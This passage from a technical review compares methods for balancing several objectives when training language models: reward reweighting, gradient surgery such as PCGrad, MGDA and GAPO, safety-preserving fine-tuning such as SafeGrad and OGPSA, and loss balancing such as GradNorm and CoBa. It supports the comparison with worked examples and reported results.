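| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

Targets up to 0.15 made no clear difference, and targets of 0.20 and 0.30 gave gains about as large as the variation between runs. Only the highest target raised accuracy substantially, and it closed less than half of the gap between joint and accuracy-only training. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so COVER increased the weight on accuracy at every step. In effect, the developer had chosen to keep raising that weight and accept longer responses.

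It would be simpler to give accuracy a high fixed weight from the start. Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights only on instruction following, where they held each objective at its average weight from a COVER run. COVER followed instructions better than this fixed version (0.714 against 0.676) and was slightly more concise, but scored lower on word count (0.729 against 0.764). The timing of the weight changes may have helped, but not on every objective.

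On programming problems, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. In summarization, it could not prevent coverage from collapsing. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. That share reached 68% by the end, but coverage finished at 0.053, almost the same as under equal weights. Once nearly every summary is about four tokens long, few sampled summaries have enough coverage for a higher weight to reinforce.

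The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy averaged 0.299 with equal weights and 0.449 with a target of 0.10. A target of 0.20 gave 0.276, and results varied widely between runs. The highest target worked best on the smaller model but produced the largest early drop on this one.

COVER did little harm when objectives were already improving together. On school maths, it ended at an accuracy of 0.830, compared with 0.848 for equal weights. But it still raised the accuracy weight on 77% of steps, because covariance can be low whether an objective has levelled off or is declining.

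### A failed test of spectral decoupling

Gradient starvation is another possible cause of interference. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs, to counter it, so Lu and Jiang tried that. At every penalty strength they tried, the model ended up choosing tokens uniformly at random and its accuracy fell to zero. The same thing happened when accuracy was the only objective, so competition between objectives did not cause the collapse.

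The penalty was far too strong. Lu and Jiang summed it over the whole vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and even at the weakest setting the gradient's length was 1,072, compared with 0.43 in an unpenalized accuracy-only run. This rules out those settings, but it doesn't show whether gradient starvation contributed to the declines. Testing that would require a much weaker penalty.

### Why the base model matters

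The covariance law doesn't explain why the same procedure usually lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5 and raised it in Qwen3. Lu and Jiang therefore analysed where a whole training run can end up. They used the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,\big(V^* - V(\theta)\big)$$

Here $V(\theta)$ is the average combined score on a prompt, $V^*$ is the highest score possible, and $\mu$ is a positive constant. When the condition holds, the gradient can be small only if the score is close to its maximum, so training cannot stall at a poor solution. Lu and Jiang derived

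$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\,\gamma - 2B\,\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

where $p^*$ is the probability the model gives to the best response, $s^*$ is that response's score and $B$ is a limit on the size of any score. The constant $\gamma$ is larger when the gradients from a response's tokens reinforce each other, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest effect that a parameter change of fixed size can have on the token scores. On this account, training could stall in one model and succeed in another because the second already gives the best response a higher probability, or because its token gradients are better aligned.

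The formula cannot support that explanation, because $\mu$ is always negative under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$ until the model is optimal. If the best response has $L$ tokens, its probability is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$, which limits $p^*/(1-p^*)$ to $1/(L\epsilon)$. Since $\gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\max}$, the first term in the brackets is at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always smaller than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. When $\mu$ is negative, the inequality holds for any model, so it cannot be used to predict where training will stall.

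Lu and Jiang also did not measure these quantities in Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, because the calculation takes too much computation for models of this size. A training method based on an approximation brought no improvement. Even a valid positive $\mu$ would guarantee progress only on the combined score, which can rise while one of its objectives falls.

The models differed most clearly in response length. Qwen3-8B's responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while those of the four other large models shrank to about 100. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen3-1.7B with equal weights and without clipping, its responses shrank to about 210 tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak. Accuracy losses therefore tended to accompany very short answers, but it is unclear from the experiments why Qwen3 usually stopped shortening its answers sooner.

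## Gradient surgery and its test against a tuned weighted sum

Gradient surgery changes the objectives' gradients before the optimizer adds them, so that progress on one objective does less damage to another. It needs a separate gradient for every objective, whereas an ordinary weighted sum needs only the gradient of the total. Researchers first tried the main methods on image recognition and simulated robots, and later on language models. In 2022, two groups reported that a plain weighted sum did as well as gradient surgery when set up carefully, which would make the extra gradients a waste of computation.

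### Removing the conflicting part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the best-known method, PCGrad, which acts only when two gradients conflict. Suppose objective 1 has the gradient $g_1 = (10, 0)$ and objective 2 has $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −10, so they conflict. PCGrad removes from $g_1$ the part that points against $g_2$:

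$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (10, 0) + 5\,(-1, 1) = (5, 5)$$

It then does the same to $g_2$, using the unaltered $g_1$:

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_2 \cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (-1, 1) + 0.1\,(10, 0) = (0, 1)$$

The two projected gradients sum to (5, 6). For a small step, each objective improves in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with the update.

| Update | Gain on objective 1 | Gain on objective 2 |
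|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (9, 1) | 90 | −8 |
| PCGrad, (5, 6) | 50 | 1 |

With PCGrad, objective 2 improves slightly instead of getting worse, but total progress is slower, at 51 instead of 82. With two objectives, a small enough PCGrad step never makes either one worse. With three or more, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

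The update (5, 6) is also a weighted sum of the gradients, $1.1\,g_1 + 6\,g_2$. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad is always equivalent to reweighting the losses in this way. A developer who kept objective 1's weight at 1 and gave objective 2 any weight between 5 and 10 would also have improved both objectives here. PCGrad, unlike this fixed weighting, computes its weights automatically and revises them at every step.

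Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. Conflict alone isn't harmful, in their view, because the plain sum still improves the total. On a sharply curved loss, the dominant objective gains less from a step than its gradient predicts, and the other objective loses more. They prove that a PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step when all of these conditions are strong enough and the learning rate is large enough. PCGrad can get stuck if the gradients are exactly opposed. With (10, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, both projections are zero and training stops, although the plain sum would have improved the total. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because real gradients are noisy.

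PCGrad's most striking results came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With PCGrad, one network learned all 10 tasks in a small collection and about 70% of the 50 tasks in a larger one. Ordinary joint training failed to learn half of the tasks in either collection. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the small collection and 15 million more on the large one. Ordinary joint training had therefore crowded out tasks that the same algorithm could learn separately, and PCGrad appeared to prevent this.

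PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, so a difference in length alone doesn't trigger it. The gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1) don't conflict, so objective 1 still gains 100 times as much as objective 2. PCGrad would also have changed little in the runs where Lu and Jiang found mostly zero or positive cosines between gradients.

### Giving the smallest gradient the most weight

An older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), does respond to differences in length. It considers every weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, and picks the shortest. For (10, 0) and (0, 1), with weight $\alpha$ on the first, the squared length is

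$$100\,\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$$

This is smallest at $\alpha = 1/101$, so the small gradient gets 100/101 of the weight. The update is about (0.10, 0.99), and each objective gains 0.99. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gains are equal whenever every objective has a weight above zero. If no direction improves every objective, the shortest average has length zero and MGDA stops.

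The rule helps when an objective's gradient is small because training has neglected it, but a gradient also shrinks as its objective nears the optimum. Suppose objective 2 is nearly optimal and its gradient has shrunk to (0, 0.01). MGDA then assigns 99.9999% of the weight to objective 2, and objective 1 gains 0.0001 per step, compared with 100 under the plain sum.

Reinforcement learning adds a third possibility. If the responses within each group of a batch all tie on a reward, that reward has no gradient. The shortest average of the gradients would then be zero, and MGDA would make no update on any objective. A hard objective that the model never achieves could therefore stop the easy ones from improving.

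*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) demonstrated the stall on a two-parameter problem in which both objectives had the same best solution. One objective was a simple bowl and the other was a steep circular valley. Plain MGDA reached the bottom of the valley, where that objective's gradient vanished, and then made almost no further progress on the bowl. An equal-weight sum reached the shared solution in 1,201 steps.

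Their own variant took 265 steps. It divides each gradient by the objective's current loss before computing the weights. An objective with a large loss and a gentle slope is probably far from its minimum, so it gets more weight. The division assumes the lowest possible loss is about zero, which is true of this toy problem but not of every training objective.

### Staying close to the average gradient

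Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) is a compromise between the plain average and MGDA. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the average gradient $g_0$ and allow the update to differ from it by at most $c\,\|g_0\|$. Within that range, CAGrad picks the update that gives the worst-off objective the largest gain:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

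Setting $c$ to 0 gives the plain average, and a very large $c$ gives MGDA's direction. With the conflicting gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), the second objective still gets worse unless $c$ is above about 0.62, so smaller positive values reduce the harm without eliminating it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for $c$ below 1, CAGrad converges only to points where the gradient of the average loss is zero, as ordinary gradient descent does. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at other points, depending on where training starts. CAGrad is therefore meant to improve the path to a solution of the equally weighted problem, and it won't correct the weights if equal ones were a poor choice.

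Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to language models and let the developer choose the weights. They found that CAGrad's correction could shift the update too far towards an objective the developer had given little weight. Their method, RACO, caps each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarization and safety, using Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. However, RACO then rescales the correction to its full length, which weakens the cap. If the correction consists entirely of one objective's gradient, the cap has no effect.

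### Rescaled gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues wanted MGDA's balancing without its bias toward finished objectives. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ and then applies the minimum-length rule. The table shows the effect on the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1).

| Method | Direction of update | Gain on objective 1 for each unit gained on objective 2 |
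|---|---|---|
| Plain sum or PCGrad | (10, 1) | 100 |
| MGDA | (1, 10) | 1 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (1, 1) | 10 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | (10, 1) | 100 |

With $p = 2$ and gradients at right angles, GAPO moves in the same direction as the plain sum. With $p = 1$ and only two objectives, it scales both gradients to the same length and averages them, whatever the angle between them. A small step in that direction improves both objectives unless the gradients are exactly opposed, in which case they cancel. Averaging two conflicting gradients therefore harms one of the objectives only if the gradients also differ in length.

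Objectives with longer gradients gain more under GAPO. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because they assume a long gradient is a sign that an objective still needs work. Wu and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on that assumption, since the task with the longest gradient often had the least left to gain.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, using one learned model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. To save memory, they computed the balance from only the last layer's gradients. The table shows scores on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset they trained on.

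| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF (reward with a safety constraint) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL (reward weights change in training) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
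| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat the other joint methods on both scores. However, the same two models supplied the training rewards and the scores, so a policy could score well partly by learning those models' quirks. GPT-4o also preferred GAPO with $p = 1$ to Safe RLHF, on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness.

The table doesn't include a fixed weighted sum, which Li and colleagues compared separately with a version of GAPO that accepts chosen weights. They trained models with both methods, giving helpfulness 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the weight. GAPO usually did better at 40% and 60%, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 20% and 80%. However, the same weight means different things in the two methods, because GAPO applies it to gradients of equal length and the weighted sum applies it to rewards with different spreads. A fair comparison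 would therefore use the whole trade-off curves, and four points give only a rough outline of each.

### Protecting safety from a user's data

When companies let customers fine-tune their models, the conflict between the customer's task and safety is especially clear, because the customer's data may contain examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradients of the customer's task and a safety objective. It was 0.02 when none of the customer's examples were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and −0.16 when all were.

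When the task and safety gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. The safety objective rewards the model for giving the same token probabilities as the original, safe model on a small set of harmful prompts.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with harmful examples mixed in. The methods that needed trusted safety data used 100 examples of it. A safety classifier then judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

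| Defence | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 15% | Unsafe answers, 25% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Safety prompt added back after training | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Results were similar on two other tasks and two other models. With 20% harmful data, replacing SafeGrad's safety objective with ordinary training on refusals raised the share of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 11.7%. That was still far below the 32.7% that resulted from mixing in safety examples.

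Some of the rest of that gap may come from giving safety more weight rather than from the projection. The safety examples made up only about a tenth of the mixed dataset, whereas SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step. None of the five baselines adds the same safety gradient without the projection, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The projection could still matter. With a cosine of −0.05 and equal weights, the plain sum harms safety only if the task gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. This could easily happen with SafeGrad's safety objective. Training begins with an exact copy of the original model, so there is no difference to correct and the safety gradient starts at zero. A fixed weight therefore has no effect at first, while the projection becomes active as soon as the model begins to drift from the original.

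The protection roughly quadrupled the memory and time needed for fine-tuning, from 7.3 to 27.7 gigabyte-hours. The version trained on refusals needed 14.4.

### Protecting abilities from safety training

Safety training can also damage a model's general abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used projection to limit this loss. Its method, OGPSA, computes gradients on two small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and removes everything along those directions from the safety gradient. PCGrad would remove only a harmful component, but OGPSA also removes one that would have helped, because it aims to leave the general objectives unchanged.

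They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, first to imitate good responses and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. StrongREJECT and WildChat test how safely a model handles harmful requests, IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA tests factual accuracy on short questions.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA |
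|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama, safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama, with general data mixed in | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama, OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, with general data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 |
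| Qwen, OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA prevented nearly all of the loss in instruction following while barely reducing safety. On Llama, it prevented about 60% of the loss, but the WildChat score fell by 14 points. Mixing in general data also protected abilities, but it reduced safety much more. Sun and colleagues tested only one mixing ratio, equal numbers of safety and general examples, so a smaller share of general data might have balanced safety and abilities better.

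The headline figure is an average gain over ten tests, which rose from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. Because it averages percentage changes from the starting score, tests with very low starting scores have an enormous influence. Moving from 0.3 to 3.3 on SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement on Llama. Without that test, ordinary safety training would have had the higher average, at about 31% against 29%. The individual test scores are better evidence, and they show a useful but uneven benefit.

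OGPSA also protects only the abilities the developer chooses data for. After DPO alone, Qwen scored 3.2 on SimpleQA when the protected direction came from truthfulness data, and 1.9 when it came from helpfulness data. The directions also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.5, no better than without projection. In the imitation stage, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data.

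### The case for the plain sum

Kurin and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had compared the special methods with a badly trained baseline. They compared PCGrad, MGDA and several others with an equally weighted sum, and they allowed the sum the standard remedies for overfitting and instability:

- Multi-MNIST, where a network reads two overlapping handwritten digits
- CelebA, where it predicts 40 attributes of a face
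- Cityscapes, where it labels street scenes and estimates distances
- Meta-World, the robot tasks on which PCGrad had done so well

No method consistently beat the plain sum on any of the benchmarks. On Meta-World, Kurin and colleagues normalized the rewards, stored more past experience for training and penalized large parameters. With these changes, the plain sum did as well as PCGrad on the 10-task version. On the 50-task version, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was within the noise, and PCGrad took more than a week to train compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum.

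Kurin and colleagues think the special methods had looked better partly because they reduce overfitting. When the researchers removed the other safeguards against overfitting on CelebA, training on the plain sum quickly brought the training losses close to their minimum, so conflicting gradients weren't preventing the model from learning. The model then began to do worse on new images. The special methods overfitted later, and stopping training on the plain sum early gave the same performance.

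*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the methods could beat the best fixed weights. The researchers trained small models to translate English into both French and a second language, varying French's share of the data from 10% to 90% and trying six learning rates at each share. The resulting 54 models traced a trade-off curve between the two languages. When the second language was Chinese or German, PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods all produced models on that curve, but none beat it. In the English–French–Chinese runs, the weights that the methods computed mostly stayed nearly constant during training.

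With Romanian, which had far less data, a fixed mix of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages at once. The special methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse. Fixed weights also gave the best results on Cityscapes, mostly with less than 20% of the weight on labelling the scene. This conflicts with the other critique, in which Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough on Cityscapes.

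Computing separate gradients cut the translation models' training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that making the network four times as deep slowed training by about the same amount. The deeper network improved the whole trade-off curve, which none of the special methods had done.

They also collected published error rates for CelebA, where lower is better.

| Source of figures | Weighted sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
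|---|---|---|---|
| Range in five earlier papers | 8.71–9.99% | 8.25–10.82% | 8.69–10.01% |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23% | 9.53% | 9.35% |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73% | 9.24% | 8.89% |

Results for the same method vary more between papers than results for different methods vary within Xin and colleagues' tests. Some of the low published figures look like scores on validation images, which researchers also use to choose the best version of a model. In the translation experiments, results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search of learning rates as across random seeds. A difference can therefore look reliable over several seeds but come from a badly chosen learning rate.

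### The cost of finding good weights

The strongest practical reply is that someone has to find those weights. Xin and colleagues themselves call their search "computationally prohibitive". In steps of 10%, two objectives needed nine weightings. Four objectives would need 84, and training each weighting at six learning rates would mean 504 models. A developer with the budget for only one large training run may prefer a method that picks reasonable weights during training.

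That argument is weaker if the method makes the run require much more computation. Lu and Jiang point out that GAPO needs a separate backward pass, the computationally heavy step that produces a gradient, for each objective. At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured, two runs with fixed weights take less time than one run with separate gradients. An automatic method also has to reach a trade-off that the developer wants. PCGrad and MGDA don't let the developer control the trade-off directly, and adding such control brings back the problem of choosing weights.

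### Trade-offs that no fixed weights select

Fixed weights also have a mathematical limit. Suppose a model can reach only three outcomes, with the following losses.

| Outcome | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are on the Pareto front, since moving from one to another always makes some objective worse. But no weighted sum selects C. If the weights add up to 1, C always scores 0.6, while at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or less. The front is non-convex because C lies on the worse side of the straight line between A and B.

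Minimizing the largest weighted loss instead of the sum does select C. At equal weights its largest weighted loss is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for A and B. This is the Tchebycheff method, which trains slowly because its gradient jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

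$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(f_i - z_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is an objective's loss, $z_i$ is the best possible loss for that objective, and a smaller $\mu$ brings the formula closer to the true maximum. The formula combines the losses into one number, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective. So even if fixed weights miss part of the front, gradient surgery isn't the only way to reach it.

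It is unclear how much this limit matters for language models, which sample their responses at random. A model that produced A half the time and B half the time would have an average loss of 0.5 on each objective, which is better than C on both. A flexible enough model could therefore fill in the bends of the front, as long as only averages matter. A user who wants every answer to be both correct and harmless would still prefer C to an even chance of getting one or the other. Xin and colleagues found no sign of the limit in their experiments, since no special method beat their fixed-weight curves.

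### From image tasks to language models

Results could differ in settings that neither critique tested. Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning and say that reinforcement learning remains an open question. Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, but their robots trained repeatedly on stored experience. GRPO normally uses only fresh responses, so when an objective falls behind, the model also produces fewer of the successful responses it needs to learn that objective. A method that reacts during training could help more there, if it reacts before those successes disappear.

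There is little direct evidence from language models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared their variant with an equal-weight sum while training a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model by DPO on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They scored each method by how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to strong reference answers, minus how often it preferred the reference answers. Their variant beat equal weights on all four objectives, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. It was also the only method that improved overall quality by a statistically significant amount over the untrained model, with a gain of 2.3 points. In Lu and Jiang's reinforcement learning runs, models trained with MGDA followed instructions less well than those trained with equal weights.

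None of these experiments searched over weights for the weighted sum the way Xin and colleagues did. Li and colleagues tried four weightings, Vári-Kakas and colleagues tried one, and Yi and colleagues did not test the matching weighted sum. The gains from GAPO and SafeGrad may be real, but well-chosen fixed weights might have produced them too. A fair test would give both approaches the same total computation, so a method that needs a separate gradient for each objective would compete against the best of several weighted sums.

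## Shifting weight toward objectives that lag

Loss balancing keeps the weighted sum but changes its weights during training so that objectives progress at similar rates. When one objective improves quickly, its weight falls and the others gain influence. This requires a way to tell when an objective has fallen behind. Researchers have tried using losses, gradients and rewards, but relying on any of them can mean picking the wrong objective.

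### GradNorm

In *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017), each task has a target gradient length that depends on how far its loss has fallen. Let $G_i$ be the length of the gradient of task $i$'s weighted loss, and $\bar G$ the average length over all tasks. Dividing a task's current loss by its initial loss gives the fraction that remains. Dividing that fraction by its average over all tasks gives $r_i$, which is above 1 for a task that is behind. The target is

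$$G_i \;\to\; \bar G \; r_i^{\,\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ favours slow tasks more strongly, and $\alpha = 0$ makes the target gradient lengths equal. GradNorm adjusts the weights to reduce the total distance between actual and target lengths, then rescales them so that they sum to the number of tasks.

Suppose task A's gradient is ten times as long as task B's, and task A has also learned faster. The table shows one update with $\alpha = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.025 for the weights.

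| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient length | 10 | 1 |
| Loss remaining | 40% | 80% |
| $r_i$ | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Target length | 3.67 | 7.33 |
| Weight after the gradient step | 0.75 | 1.025 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.85 | 1.15 |

A's weight moves further because changing it affects gradient length ten times as much as changing B's. If the losses stayed at these levels, repeated updates would bring the weights to about 0.10 for A and 1.90 for B, where B's gradient is twice as long as A's.

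Chen and colleagues tested the method on photographs of rooms, using one network to estimate depth, label objects and predict which way each surface faced. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Training | Depth error | Labelling error | Surface error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 1.038 | 70.0 | 0.169 |
| Equal weights | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
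| Fixed at GradNorm's average weights | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

Equal weights crowded out the surface task, and GradNorm recovered about four-fifths of the performance that task had lost. Retraining with the weights fixed at their averages from the GradNorm run worked about as well, so most of the benefit came from finding good weights rather than changing them during training. This result fits Xin and colleagues' later finding that GradNorm did not beat the best fixed weights.

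GradNorm finds those weights with little extra computation. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient lengths only in the last layer that the tasks shared, which added about 5% to training time. On a larger version of the dataset, they trained 100 networks for 15,000 steps with fixed task weights chosen at random, and none did as well as GradNorm after the same number of steps.

### Slow learning or noisy data

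Another well-known method, uncertainty weighting, gives less weight to tasks with noisier data. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) introduced it for tasks measured in different units. For squared-error losses, the network usually minimizes

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the estimated noise of task $i$, learned along with the other parameters. For a given loss, the best choice is $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$, so the task's weight is $1/(2L_i)$. A task therefore gains weight as its loss falls. GradNorm takes no account of this noise, as *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) points out, and instead tries to equalize the pace of learning.

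The two methods can favor different tasks. Suppose two tasks both start with a loss of 1, and the first has fallen to 0.1 and the second to 0.8. With $\alpha = 1.5$, GradNorm's target gradient for the second task is about 23 times as long as for the first, while uncertainty weighting gives the first task eight times the weight of the second. The losses alone don't show whether the second task is merely slow, in which case GradNorm's choice makes sense, or its remaining loss is noise, in which case uncertainty weighting's does.

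In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the lagging tasks could still improve. A network located landmarks on faces and classified gender, smiling, glasses and head pose. At the higher of two image resolutions, equal weights gave an 18.6% error rate on gender. Uncertainty weighting shifted weight towards the landmarks, and the gender error rose to 38.1%. GradNorm often cut the landmark weight to 0.01 or less, which lowered the gender error to 14.4% without making the network locate landmarks less accurately.

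### Validation losses in language models

A training loss can keep falling because the model is memorizing its examples. Two systems from the Chinese company Ant Group therefore measured progress on validation data, which the model doesn't train on.

The earlier one, *MFTCoder* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuned models on five programming tasks. The largest dataset had about seven times as many examples as the smallest. MFTCoder averaged the loss over the tokens in each task and then over the tasks, so a large dataset didn't receive extra weight. A 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model trained this way solved 60.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python test. The model solved 57.9% when it trained on all the data as one task and 59.8% when it trained on code completion alone.

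MFTCoder also included a rule that raised the weight of whichever task's validation loss was falling most slowly. Every model in the comparison used only the averaging, so the reported gains didn't come from this rule. Liu and colleagues found that using FAMO, the method behind the rule, to balance the tasks' learning speeds roughly doubled training time without a matching benefit.

Gong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CoBa*, made this kind of balancing cheaper by using the slopes of the validation losses, which don't require extra gradients. CoBa divides each task's validation loss by its initial value and fits a straight line to recent measurements. If $a_i$ is the slope of that line and there are $K$ tasks, the first of CoBa's two scores is

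$$\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{K a_i}{\sum_j |a_j|}\right)$$

The softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. With slopes of −0.003 and −0.001, the faster task gets 27% of the weight and the slower one gets 73%.

This score fails when a task begins to overfit and its validation loss rises. If the slopes change to −0.001 and +0.001, the overfitting task gets 88% of the weight, which would probably make the overfitting worse. CoBa's second score compares each task's slope with that task's recent slopes and favours tasks that are still improving as steadily as before. If the first task has kept a steady slope and the second task's rise is as steep as its average recent slope, this score gives them 88% and 12%. CoBa relies on the first score while all tasks are improving and shifts to the second when a task begins to level off or get worse.

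The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over several programming languages. The first two columns are for code completion by models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and the last is for unit-test writing by the smaller model.

| Training | Completion, 1.3B | Completion, 13B | Unit tests, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 27.4 | 49.0 | 9.1 |
| Equal weights | 27.6 | 49.5 | 15.9 |
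| GradNorm | 27.1 | 49.4 | 15.2 |
| CoBa | 29.4 | 52.9 | 17.7 |

Gong and colleagues report that CoBa beats the second-best method by up to 13%. That figure compares CoBa's score of 17.7 on unit tests with another adaptive method's 15.6. Equal weights scored 15.9, so the gain over the actual second-best method was about 11%. GradNorm was also at a disadvantage here because its weights used the language model's very small learning rate and barely moved from their equal starting values.

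CoBa made training modestly slower. For the larger model, an epoch, or one pass through the training data, took 230 minutes, compared with 189 with equal weights. Removing the second score lowered the smaller model's completion average from 29.4 to 28.1, so its protection against overfitting may explain much of the improvement.

Equal weights already matched or beat separate training on these averages, so there was little crowding out to fix. Translating code from Java to C++ was one clear case of it. The model solved 42.7% of these problems when trained only on translation, 28.7% after joint training with equal weights, and 28.1% with CoBa. CoBa couldn't correct the drop because it tracked all code translation as one task, and translation as a whole had improved.

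### Reweighting by gradient in reinforcement learning

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts reward weights during reinforcement learning. One of its two methods computes a gradient $g_i$ for each objective and measures the objective's influence as

$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k = \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} g_i \cdot g_k$$

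An objective has a high influence if its own gradient is long or if improving it also improves the others. The method multiplies each weight by an exponential of the influence and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

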